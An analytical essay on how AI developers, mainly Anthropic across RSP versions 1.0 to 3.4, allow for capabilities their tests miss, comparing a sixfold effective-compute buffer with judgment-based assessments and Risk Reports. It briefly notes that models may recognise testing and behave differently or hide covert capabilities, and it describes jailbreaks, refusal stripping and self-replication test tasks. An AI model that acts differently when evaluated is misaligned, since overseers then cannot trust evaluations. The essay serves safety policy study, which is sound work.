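# Fixed numeric safety margins or overall judgment: how AI developers allow for capabilities their tests miss

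## Why capability tests need a safety margin

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer says which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic published one of the earliest, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, according to Anthropic's announcement of the RSP's third version (Anthropic, 2026). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since started to require such documents from frontier developers.

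Under these frameworks, a developer promises to apply stricter safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.1, 2025) is the ability to significantly help people with roughly an undergraduate science education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that can do this needs stronger protection against misuse and against theft of its weights, the learned numbers that anyone with suitable hardware can run. Otherwise, the ordinary rules still apply. The developer has to find out whether its model has reached the threshold, and does so mostly by testing.

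### Why a test gives only a lower bound

To measure what a model can do, testers must first get it to show its full ability, which developers call elicitation. The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model so that testers can measure everything it is likely to be capable of. Testers write better prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. They also build scaffolding, which is software that lets the model plan, act in steps, use tools or work with other models. These are all post-training enhancements, meaning they improve a trained model's performance without repeating the main training run. Customers and attackers can also use them.

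Success in a capability test is stronger evidence than failure. A model that completes a task can do it, unless it had already seen the answer, but a model that fails may still succeed when someone later tries other prompts, other tools or more attempts. Anthropic (2023) acknowledged in version 1.0 of its policy that nobody could yet truly put an upper bound on what a generative model can do.

A model can also fail a test of a task it could have done because it was trained to refuse harmful requests, so testers need versions without that training. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists limitations of the company's argument that misaligned models (models with goals their makers did not intend) pose little danger, including that covert capabilities might be stronger, and awareness of being evaluated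 more common, than the company believes.

Test results are evidence of the least a model can do, but to judge whether it is below a threshold, developers need to know the most it can do. They try to allow for this difference by leaving some distance, called the elicitation buffer, between their test results and the threshold.

### Three gaps that a margin may have to cover

At least three things can put a model over a capability threshold after it has tested below it, and an allowance made for one may offer little protection against another.

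The simplest reason for a margin is that a model keeps gaining ability during training, and serious tests take time. Suppose a developer gives testers a copy of a half-trained model on 1 March and keeps training the model while they work. On 1 April the testers report that the copy is harmless, but the model itself has had another month of training since the copy was made. Anthropic designed the margin in version 1.0 mainly for this problem, with a new test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and a target buffer of sixfold.

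Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Raw compute is a poor guide to ability because researchers keep finding algorithms that get more out of the same calculation. Effective compute adjusts for this, so models with equal effective compute should be equally capable. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement in performance equal to what the developer would get by multiplying the baseline model's training compute by K. A footnote in version 3.4 (2026) gives the example of a developer that trains with three times the compute and algorithms that have become three times as efficient, which increases effective compute ninefold.

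The unit in which a margin is stated is harder to measure than to define. In 2023 Anthropic proposed to track how capabilities scale using a measure such as a model's error in predicting text held back from training. By March 2025, eighteen months after it first stated a margin in this unit, the company planned to use a weighted mix of datasets closer to the dangers in question, such as coding and science, and described how to measure scaling as an open research question.

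Even if the model doesn't change after the test, the tester may underrate it by eliciting its capabilities poorly. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported in its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the tester collects several answers and keeps the best. The company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

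But omissions like these can matter a good deal. If a model solves a task on one attempt in ten, a tester who allows a single attempt will usually record a failure. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so an attacker who collects ten answers and can recognise a good one succeeds about 65 per cent of the time.

Tests also miss capabilities that depend on techniques invented after a model's release. For example, a developer might test whether a model can break into a computer network and find that it loses track of the task after a few steps, even when the testers use every method they know. Eight months after release, an outside programmer might publish free scaffolding that splits a long job into short ones, keeps notes, and shares the work among several copies of the model, allowing the same weights to complete the break-in. More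 diligent testing before release would not have revealed this capability.

The example is invented, but the tools available to models do change this quickly. Anthropic recalled that large language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in September 2023, but that by February 2026 they could browse the web, run code, operate computers and take long series of actions on their own. Better training accounts for part of that change, so it isn't a clean measure of what enhancements alone can add.

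Version 1.0 did allow for enhancements that already existed. Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if it could do the dangerous thing either immediately or after further work for less than 1 per cent of its training cost. But "further work" meant the best techniques the company knew of at the time, which excluded future ones. To allow for those, Anthropic relied on the buffer and promised to test again every three months, regardless of any change in compute, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

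The three gaps are easy to confuse, and the first policy confused them to some extent. Anthropic expected that "given the safety buffer" it would seldom have to withdraw a model already on sale if the model turned out to be more capable than the tests had suggested. Anthropic had sized that buffer for the interval between tests, but was relying on it to cover weak elicitation too.

### When the weights leave the developer's hands

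As long as a model runs only on servers that the developer controls, the developer can respond to later discoveries by testing again when a new technique appears, adding filters, limiting access or taking the model down. If Anthropic had found that it had underestimated a model's capabilities, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy would have required it to stop offering the model to new customers while it checked existing customers' uses for serious risks.

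None of this works on a copy that a thief has taken or that the developer has published for download. Nobody can recall such a copy, and its holder can strip out the training that makes it refuse, which Anthropic thought would almost certainly cost less than that same 1 per cent. The holder can also apply any enhancement devised later. Growth between tests stops mattering once training is over, and a developer can correct weak elicitation by testing again, even if it can no longer act on the results. But later enhancement can continue for as long as the file exists. The margin therefore has to be wide enough on the day the weights get out, because the developer can't widen it afterwards.

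Anthropic has acknowledged from the start that advances in post-training are hard to estimate. For that reason, it saw a small risk in 2023 that a stolen model of the next danger level might survive and spread on its own after such advances. In version 2.1 of its policy, the company said it included headroom for a model that someone steals, or modifies through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products, "in the months following testing". It added that these effects were very difficult to estimate in the current state of research. A period of months looks short, because a stolen model can be used indefinitely. An old model can become less dangerous if defences improve, and Anthropic's first policy allowed for this, but the company refused to count a model as safer merely because a competitor had released something just as dangerous.

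### A number or a judgment

Anthropic has tried both fixed numeric margins and overall judgment over three generations of its policy, which began with versions 1.0 (September 2023), 2.0 (October 2024) and 3.0 (February 2026).

One way to allow for capabilities that tests miss is to set a fixed numeric margin. The developer states in advance how far below the threshold, in some unit, its tests should trigger a response, and designs the tests to match. When a test does so, the developer either has the next set of safeguards ready or stops. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's RSP measured the margin in effective compute. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Because the developer chooses the number before it knows how any particular model will perform, it has no preferred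 result to protect at that point. It also does not need to argue afresh about each model.

The other answer is a reasoned judgment about the model as a whole, called a capability assessment. The developer sets no factor, but gathers evidence (of four kinds, in version 2.1) and argues that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold unless there are surprising advances in enhancements that a moderately resourced group could use. If it cannot make that case, it must treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold. Version 3.4 relies more heavily on argument. In it, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument for safety at each threshold, and commits to publishing Risk Reports with its own evidence and reasoning every three to six months. The European Commission's voluntary code also leaves the margin to judgment. Developers who sign it must apply a safety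 margin that accounts for under-elicitation and for capability gains after the assessment, and must give details of it to the EU's AI Office. The code sets no figure for the margin and requires only that it be "appropriate" to the risk.

### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can check the commitment. A commitment is falsifiable if people can say in advance what observation would show that the developer had broken it. Numeric limits make this easier. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it could report that one round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month limit, and people could agree that this was late without agreeing on how to assess risk. It is much harder to say what would break a promise to argue well. In version 3.4, Anthropic concedes that one actor's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

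But a precise safety margin is of little use if nobody can measure it. In its review of the first year, Anthropic also admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions about buffers at all. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. A developer that cannot tell whether its tests trigger at a sixth of the threshold or at half of it is already using judgment under the fixed rule, only less openly. Defenders of a fixed number have to explain why a crude figure is still better than none.

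Commercial pressure is a reason to prefer a fixed numeric margin. Under both version 2.1 and version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the final decision belongs to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Both work for a company that wants to sell the model. The temptation to decide that a model is below a threshold is greatest when the model is close to it, which is also when the evidence is least clear. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Outside reviewers, whom the company must now bring in for some Risk Reports, may help. A fixed margin would protect only partly against commercial pressure, because the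 board could approve an amendment changing it.

The last dispute is over which unit to measure the margin in. Compute is a natural unit for growth during training, but it is less clear that it can express what a model gains from a browser, tools or a team of other models. Researchers have proposed a conversion, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. Anthropic did not use a conversion in version 2.1. It measured growth from training in effective compute but counted six calendar months for everything else, because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. For some gains, a factor may not exist, because a model without a network connection cannot send an email, however much compute went into training it.

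## The case for a fixed numeric margin

Anthropic used a fixed numeric margin from September 2023 to October 2024. In version 1.0 of its policy, the company stated how large the margin should be, when it would test its models, and what it would do if a model did too well on the tests. Anyone can use these details to work out how much the margin covered, and Anthropic's review of the policy's first year shows how hard the margin was to keep.

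### How the sixfold margin worked

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed its models of the time at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. The company promised that before training such a model, it would protect the weights well enough that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal them.

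A test for level 3 itself would come too late, because the dangerous model would already exist. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, described the company's approach to this problem in a May 2024 interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. He called the capabilities the company feared "red lines". Anthropic tested for easier ones, "yellow lines", because it wanted a positive result before it had trained anything really dangerous. A model that crossed a yellow line needed a new evaluation.

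Version 1.0 predates this vocabulary but contains the same idea, expressed as a number. Anthropic aimed for its warning tests to be triggered at about a sixth of the effective compute a model would need to reach the next level. It would run the tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training. It would also run them every three months, because better tools would not show up in a measure such as a model's error in predicting text.

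The appendix to the policy gives an example of a warning test, with five sample tasks for self-replication that should each take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model has to write a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to cross a network of almost undefended machines. In another, it has to train a hidden flaw into an open language model. The model gets ten tries at each task and passes if it succeeds once, because Anthropic expected that someone could easily raise a 10 per cent success rate much higher. The model triggers the warning if it passes at least half the tasks, which means three of the five.

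These details add some smaller allowances for weak elicitation to the sixfold margin. Testers could spend roughly $1,000 on computing for each attempt, about the cost of eight hours of an expert's time, and had to raise that budget if they knew of an improvement they hadn't built yet.

If an alarm went off and Anthropic already had the next level's security measures ready, it could switch them on and keep training. Otherwise it had to pause training and investigate. The policy covers three possible findings, and adds a rule for models already on sale:

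- Under rule 2a, if the test had gone off more than sixfold below the danger level and the model was not close to it, Anthropic had to write better tests and update the policy before it resumed training.
- Under rule 2b, if the model was close to the next level, training stayed off until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
- Under rule 2c, if the model had already passed the next level, the company had to lock down the weights at once, and its senior executives had to decide whether to delete them.
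- Under rule 2d, if a model on sale turned out to be able to pass the tests after all, the company had to stop offering it to new customers.

Rule 2a leaves plenty of room for judgment, since somebody has to decide whether a test was too cautious. But with a fixed number, training is off while they argue, and their conclusion has to go through the board and into the published policy. The number also helps the company, because a test that triggers much too early counts as a fault to correct.

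### The 1 per cent clause

Anthropic's red line marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous once someone has done a modest amount of extra work on it, using existing techniques and spending up to 1 per cent of its training cost. The sixfold margin comes on top of that allowance.

One per cent was more than it sounds. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had historically taken perhaps 99 per cent of the compute in many cases. On his estimate, an imagined attacker could spend about as much under the clause as a developer spent on all its own fine-tuning. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is up to $1 million.

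The weakness is that the clause limits the attacker's spending, which may have little to do with how much capability the attacker adds to the model. Connecting a model to a browser costs almost nothing, but a change like that may add more than an expensive round of fine-tuning.

### What was left of the six

The clause left out future inventions, so only the sixfold margin and the three-month tests could allow for them. Let E be the effective compute at which the warning tests go off, so that danger lies at 6E. Suppose Anthropic tests a model just under E and correctly gets no warning. If training continues, the next test triggered by compute comes after a fourfold rise, at almost 4E. That test gives a warning, but the margin left for future inventions is then only 6E divided by 4E, a factor of about 1.5.

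That is the worst case, but safety margins are meant to cover bad cases. If models are equally likely to land anywhere between one test and the next on a logarithmic scale, the alarm will typically go off at about 2E, with a threefold margin left.

Anthropic justified its choice of six only by growth in training. Six is larger than four, so training can safely continue while staff run the tests. If a training run adds E of compute every month, it reaches 4E after four months and 6E after six, which gives the testers two months to finish, or one month if the company doubles its hardware.

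The same factor of 1.5 has to cover other things too. A half-trained model hasn't had its final fine-tuning, so it may do worse on a test than its underlying ability would suggest, and Anthropic relied partly on the buffer to allow for that. Testers may also fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and outsiders may develop new enhancements. The dispute between fixed margins and overall judgment is mainly about these enhancements, but the stated reason for the number leaves them out.

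A footnote in version 2.0 of the policy lets us convert these factors into time. In it, Anthropic estimated that the compute used to train frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year from about 2018 to May 2024. It estimated that better algorithms were equivalent to a further 2.8-fold increase a year and, informally, that post-training enhancements were equivalent to another threefold. Multiplying the three gives about 35-fold a year.

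The number of years a margin lasts is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 35-fold growth a year, a factor of six lasts about six months, and a factor of 1.5 lasts about six weeks. Testing alone takes up most of those six weeks, since Anthropic hoped in version 2.0 to finish a full round of tests and reach a decision within about a month. If training stops and only enhancements continue, at threefold a year, the factor of 1.5 lasts about four and a half months.

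The same figures determine how large a margin the timetable required. When a test begins, the worst case is the growth allowed between tests, multiplied by three to the power of the number of years since the last test. If everything keeps growing at 35-fold a year, a month of testing multiplies that by about 1.34.

| Growth in effective compute between tests | Time since the last test | Margin needed when the test begins | Margin needed after a month of testing |
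|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3 months | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 6.9 | 9.3 |
| 4-fold | 1 year | 12 | 16 |
| 2-fold | 3 months | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 2-fold | 1 year | 6 | 8.1 |

The first row is version 1.0's own timetable. On these estimates, a margin of six was about right: it was enough at the start of a test and slightly too small by the end. The calculation is rough. It uses an average for the whole field, though an actual training run may be much faster, and it assumes that enhancements arrive steadily, though a single technique might bring a year's worth at once.

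A stolen model is a harder case, because the developer can't retest the thief's copy. If a thief took the weights just before a test was due, with the model near 4E, enhancements at threefold a year would bring it to the danger level in about four and a half months. If the thief took a model just under the warning level, reaching the danger level would take about twenty months.

Anthropic wrote that higher safety levels might need tests at every doubling of effective compute, or a larger buffer to allow for the pace at which people develop new post-training and elicitation techniques. Testing at every doubling would have cut the worst case from 7.1 to 3.5, well within the existing margin of six. So the company treated six as a figure for the step from level 2 to level 3, and expected the allowance for enhancements to grow as models became more dangerous.

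### What a number does that a promise to be careful does not

A fixed margin helps most when a company is under pressure. Suppose that a week before a launch, tests suggest that the new model is a factor of five away from danger. Without a fixed margin, somebody has to argue that five is too close, against colleagues who have customers waiting and can reasonably say that five is plenty. Under a sixfold rule, those colleagues have to ask for a change to the rule. In version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, that meant going to the board, which had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company, and Anthropic had to publish the change before it took effect. People can still get the rule changed, but that is slower and more embarrassing than winning an argument in a meeting.

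A fixed numeric margin also lets people who disagree about the danger agree on a rule early. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that many people doubt models will ever be capable of catastrophic harm, but that they can still accept a rule that the company takes precautions if tests show a model can do a particular thing. He was talking about thresholds in general, but the same reasoning applies to the size of the margin, because it is easier to agree on before anyone knows whose project it will delay.

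A fixed margin also helps a company plan. If it intends to train a model with twenty times the effective compute of the last one it tested, under a fourfold rule it knows in advance that it will have to stop for tests at four times and at sixteen times. If its forecasts suggest that the model will reach the warning threshold by the second test, the security team knows roughly how long it has to prepare. Anthropic promised to make such forecasts before each training run, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

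According to Joseph, the policy changed how people inside the company worked. He told 80,000 Hours that safety teams had come under the same pressure as product teams, because once a model reached level 3, missing safeguards would hold up the company's revenue. He said the teams had to succeed, and that trying was not enough. Joseph helped to found Anthropic and was speaking in favour of its policy, so he is not a neutral source. His account is still useful because the pressure he describes works only if staff believe the deadline is real. A team that expects its managers to reinterpret the margin when the time comes has less reason to hurry.

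A numeric margin also shows how a change of plan would affect risk. Anyone who proposes testing every six months instead of every three can see from the table that the worst case rises from about seven to about nine. Under a policy that says only that testing should be adequate, the same proposal seems to have no downside.

### What the first-year review showed

The best evidence on whether numbers expose lapses comes from Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy. Anthropic listed four lapses: late tests, missing elicitation techniques, tests not designed around the sixfold buffer, and the replacement of the sample self-replication tasks with others. The policy was ambiguous and might have required Anthropic to update the document before replacing the tasks. Anthropic judged that none of the four lapses had posed more than a minimal risk.

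A defender of fixed margins can point out that the company knew it was three days late only because it had set a date. If it had just promised to test "regularly", it would have had no missed deadline to record.

But the most visible lapse, the three-day delay in testing, mattered least. If enhancements add the equivalent of a threefold increase in effective compute each year, three days of them add less than 1 per cent. Leaving out best-of-N can hide a far larger gain. A test not designed to go off at a sixth of the danger level might go off at half of it, or only after the model has passed it. Outsiders could not have discovered this design flaw from the published number. They learned of it because people inside the company knew how they had built the tests and said so. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the short public summary, gives the late tests,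 the replaced tasks and the missing techniques as examples of lapses. It doesn't mention the buffer, though it links to the full list.

Even so, the buffer's inclusion in the full list is an argument for a fixed number. If Anthropic had never stated a sixfold margin, those tests would have had no margin to fall short of, and Anthropic would have had no reason to admit a shortfall.

Anthropic drew nearly the opposite lesson, concluding that its policy needed more flexibility and a better process for tracking compliance. In version 2.0, it extended the testing deadline from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. It kept a fourfold rise in effective compute as a trigger for full testing, but replaced the sixfold buffer and the 1 per cent rule with more general requirements.

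One can accept all of these findings and still reject the call for flexibility, because the problems can be fixed without giving up numbers. If three months is too short for good tests, the company can write down six months and a larger buffer to match, about nine on the estimates above. If testers forgot standard techniques, a checklist would help, and Anthropic's second lesson, about tracking compliance, already covers that.

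The missing buffer is a different problem, because a company that can't predict buffers with confidence won't fix that by picking another figure. Anthropic said it wasn't worried because capabilities were, at the time, improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that "in the future, quantitative predictions may become necessary". This position is awkward because the company gave up its numeric margin while models were comparatively harmless, yet thought it might need numbers when they became more dangerous.

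### Is six arbitrary?

Critics of fixed margins can fairly ask why the figure should be six. The only reason Anthropic gave in the policy was that six is larger than four, which is also true of five and eight. The calculation that puts the worst case near seven depends on growth estimates that Anthropic published a year later, and the company never offered it as a justification.

An arbitrary figure can still be useful. Structural engineers use conventional factors to decide how much more than the heaviest expected load a beam should carry. A slightly different factor would also be defensible, but that is no reason to judge each beam by feel. Much of the benefit comes from choosing a sensible figure early and keeping to it, and the same is true of a margin in effective compute. If experience shows that the figure is wrong, the company can change it openly, as rule 2a allowed for tests that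 triggered too early.

The comparison with engineering fails because AI developers lack the experience that engineers base their factors on. Engineers can load a beam until it snaps, and they can study buildings that fell down. If their factor is too small, they find out from failures, most of which don't kill anyone outside the building. AI developers have no comparable record of models that crossed a threshold after testing below it. Anthropic noticed the same problem when it borrowed from biosafety. The highest biosafety levels cover particular germs that already exist, while Anthropic's higher AI levels described systems that nobody had built, and it compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". A conventional factor that nobody can correct from failures is closer to a guess, although it still has the advantages of being set in advance.

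Anthropic's factor of six is also harder to apply than an engineer's, which multiplies a load that people can weigh. Anthropic had to translate a margin in effective compute into test scores. To implement the buffer, it chose what it called a "conservative" pass mark of 50 per cent on the self-replication tasks, but it gave no calculation connecting half the tasks with a sixth of the compute. Elsewhere in the same policy, it defined level 3 self-replication by a 50 per cent score on those tasks, so on one reading the warning threshold and the dangerous level are the same. On a more generous reading there is a gap between them, because the tasks are simpler than surviving in the real world, but nobody had measured its size.

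In principle, a developer could measure how much effective compute separates the pass mark on its warning tests from the pass mark on harder tests closer to the real danger. It would train a series of increasingly large models by the same method, record their scores on both sets of tests, and extend the two curves to the pass marks. This works only if the curves are smooth. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that the overall gains from more compute had been very predictable in the early scaling research, but a smooth average can hide the sudden appearance of a specific dangerous skill. The developer would also have to repeat the exercise whenever elicitation improved, because better elicitation shifts both curves, possibly by different amounts.

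There is therefore a strong case for fixing a limit in advance, but a weaker one for defining it in effective compute. A date, a number of attempts or a pass mark is just as binding, and staff can check it without a theory of scaling. The three-month deadline was a limit of this kind, and it was the only number in version 1.0 that Anthropic could say with certainty it had missed.

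## The case for an overall capability assessment

Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin when it rewrote its policy in October 2024. Its staff instead had to argue in writing that a model was far enough below every capability threshold, and to do so again whenever a model became notably more capable. The procedure is easiest to follow in version 2.1, from March 2025. Anthropic kept the same standard in version 2.2 that May, until version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026.

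### What the company had to show

The procedure had two stages. In a preliminary assessment, staff checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one given a full assessment. If it wasn't, they could stop there. If it was, Anthropic had to judge whether the model was unlikely to reach any threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements".

That phrase replaced the number six. "Widely accessible" excluded techniques that need a lot of custom infrastructure or confidential information, and "surprising" excluded breakthroughs that nobody had reason to expect. Ordinary progress still counted, so a model was too close to a threshold if it would cross it once prompting and scaffolding had improved at their usual pace, however badly it did in testing.

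Staff had to meet four requirements to make the case. They had to map the most likely and most damaging ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe. For each, they had to identify who would be involved, the route they would take, the harm that would follow, and which of the model's abilities would be the bottleneck. Anthropic also wanted a "compelling case" that no route it had left untested carried substantial risk.

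They then had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. A low score wasn't enough, so staff had to explain it and check at the time that a failure came from the model and not from a badly designed test. If outside groups had tested the same model or a similar one, their findings went into the assessment too.

The elicitation requirement replaced the 1 per cent rule. Researchers had to show that they couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model even with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's. They had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. They therefore tested versions without that training. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. Unlike a spending limit, this standard covers cheap additions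 such as a browser, because a realistic attacker would use them.

Staff also had to forecast whether more training and better elicitation would raise the model's results before the next full assessment. This was the only one of the four requirements that dealt directly with techniques nobody had invented yet. In a footnote, Anthropic described the forecasts as informal estimates of how far widely available elicitation techniques might improve and how the model would do on the same tasks when the next round began. It called both open research questions and hoped to improve the forecasts "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments".

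### Who decided, and what happened if the case failed

Staff put their findings into a Capability Report, which had to argue that the threshold was sufficiently far away and make a recommendation on releasing the model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether to release it. Anthropic promised to ask experts inside and outside the company for comments, mostly to improve its methods, though it thought the two decision-makers would probably want comments before deciding high-stakes questions. If the two chose to release the model, they had to send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but they didn't need the board's approval.

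If the company couldn't make the case, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This meant applying the level 3 safeguards and assessing the model again to confirm that it didn't need level 4. Anthropic warned in a footnote that there might be a substantial period in which models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company couldn't rule out the danger, and so chose the stronger safeguards. Anthropic has since said that it handled uncertain cases this way, and it first activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025.

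This default is the best feature of the 2.x procedure. Under version 1.0, work on a model could continue if it didn't trigger the warning tests, even if the tests were badly built, as the ones Anthropic hadn't designed around the sixfold buffer turned out to be. Version 2.1 required staff to explain why a model hadn't triggered a test before that result could clear it. A rule with a fixed margin could use the same default by treating a model as dangerous unless staff can show that their tests trigger at a sixth of the threshold, but Anthropic didn't write its 2023 rule that way.

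### Which numbers survived

Anthropic required a full assessment if a model was "notably more capable", which it defined as either a gain of at least fourfold in effective compute, measured by automated tests in the areas of concern, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at any time.

Fourfold growth kept its old role as a trigger, but without a stated margin behind it.

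| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.1 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | A fourfold rise triggers the warning tests | A fourfold rise triggers a full assessment | No figure; releasing a "significantly more capable" model triggers a published analysis |
| Time | Tests every three months | Six months of accumulated elicitation methods trigger a full assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months |
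| Distance from the threshold | A sixfold buffer | "Unlikely" to reach it without surprising advances | The company's argument about overall risk |
| Effort on elicitation | Up to 1 per cent of training cost | What a realistic attacker could do | No stated level |

The two triggers in version 2.1 still imply a margin, if one takes the standard seriously. A company that clears a model, then allows almost fourfold growth and almost six months of better elicitation before it properly assesses the model again, is claiming that its margin covers both. The earlier calculation gave a factor of about seven to nine for that timetable, so an honest assessor would have needed at least as large a margin as the old rule required, though nobody had to write the figure down.

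If a model only just passed, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could choose to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the level 3 safeguards were ready. Another rule in version 2.1 was stricter. If a model needed level 3 security that the company didn't yet have, Anthropic had to pause the training of any other model that reached at least the same effective compute.

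Anthropic used the six-month trigger because it lacked a metric of elicitation, and it described the search for one as ongoing research. A fixed interval does not shorten when somebody publishes a technique worth a year of ordinary progress. Under the 2.x rules, only the officer's discretion covered that case.

### Why Anthropic preferred an argument

In its log of changes, Anthropic gave several reasons for the October 2024 rewrite. Tests chosen in advance might miss new risks, or might trigger long before a model reached the level that mattered. The company's most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve them beforehand was impractical. Specific methods could go out of date as researchers made new discoveries. The company also couldn't yet predict buffers with confidence, as its first-year review had admitted.

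That last reason is a problem for both sides. If nobody can say how far a model is from a threshold, a promise that it is "sufficiently" far below looks no better founded than a promise that it is six times below. Supporters of overall judgment have to reply that people can sometimes judge whether a model is safely below a threshold even if they can't measure the distance.

Suppose two models each complete two of the ten stages of a simulated attack on a computer network. One understands every stage but loses track of its plan after the second. The other can't find the software flaw it needs for the third stage, even when an expert points to the part of the program that contains it. A rule based only on the score would give both models the same margin, even though a programmer could probably help the first within weeks by writing scaffolding that keeps notes, while the second may need another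 round of training.

Under version 2.1, staff should have told the models apart, because they had to identify the abilities that held a model back and explain its test results. They would have struggled to argue that only a surprising advance could bring the first model up to the threshold, since keeping notes is a very easy advance to foresee. This is a strong argument for judgment when the worry is later enhancement, because enhancements fix particular weaknesses and a single multiplier doesn't account for how easy each weakness is to fix.

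The argument depends on staff correctly diagnosing why a model fails. They may conclude that the model lacks a capability when it only needs a prompt nobody has found yet, and a company that wants to release the model has a motive to accept that conclusion.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic had expected models to fall fairly clearly above or below the capability thresholds it set in advance, but by February 2026 it had found those thresholds "far more ambiguous" in practice. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic called this situation the "zone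 of ambiguity".

A margin is of limited use inside such a zone, whether it is a number or a judgment, because both assume there is a line to keep away from. In version 3.0, Anthropic therefore moved from clearing individual models to publishing Risk Reports, which cover all its public models and any internal ones that could pose significant additional risks. Each report has to set out how the models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place. The company then has to estimate how much risk remains despite these safeguards, discuss whether it thinks it has crossed any threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. It also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

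This changes the purpose of an allowance for missed capabilities. Under the first two generations of the policy, the allowance kept a model out of a category that called for stronger safeguards. In a Risk Report, a model can be above a threshold and still pose a low risk if the safeguards are good, so underestimating its abilities matters to the extent that the missed abilities would let it defeat those safeguards or make a breach more harmful. That is arguably closer to what people care about. But staff no longer have to cover elicitation and a forecast of later enhancements under their own headings, as version 2.1 required, though they may well discuss both as part of the evidence.

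Anthropic used this method in its August 2026 report. It built its argument about misaligned models from eight numbered claims, beginning with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and then listed limitations before giving an overall assessment of the risk. The numbering lets a critic say which step is wrong. Outsiders can also disagree with the report's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and saw a private version of the report, agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

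Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a report covers a model above its threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version omits important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and have 30 days to comment publicly. For other reports, readers depend largely on the company's own account, a concern GovAI also has about the new system.

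### "Significantly more capable"

Risk Reports are three to six months apart, so version 3.0 also required Anthropic to publish an update when it released a model that it judged "significantly more capable" than any in the latest report, discussing how the model changed the analysis. Anthropic revised the rule in May 2026. Under version 3.4, it compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly, including in the system cards it publishes with new models. If a model is used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

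No number defines "significantly". The wording is close to the "notably more capable" of version 2.1, but Anthropic had defined that phrase with thresholds of a fourfold rise and six months. The company kept the useful practice of comparing a model with ones it has already analysed, so a series of small improvements can't escape attention for ever just because each is small.

The new trigger is less suited to enhancements. Under version 2.1, staff had to check existing models as well as new ones, and the six-month clock ran even if nobody trained anything. In version 3.4, the trigger for public models applies when Anthropic releases a model. If an outside programmer publishes scaffolding that makes a year-old model much more dangerous, that trigger does not require an early analysis, and the issue can wait until the next regular report.

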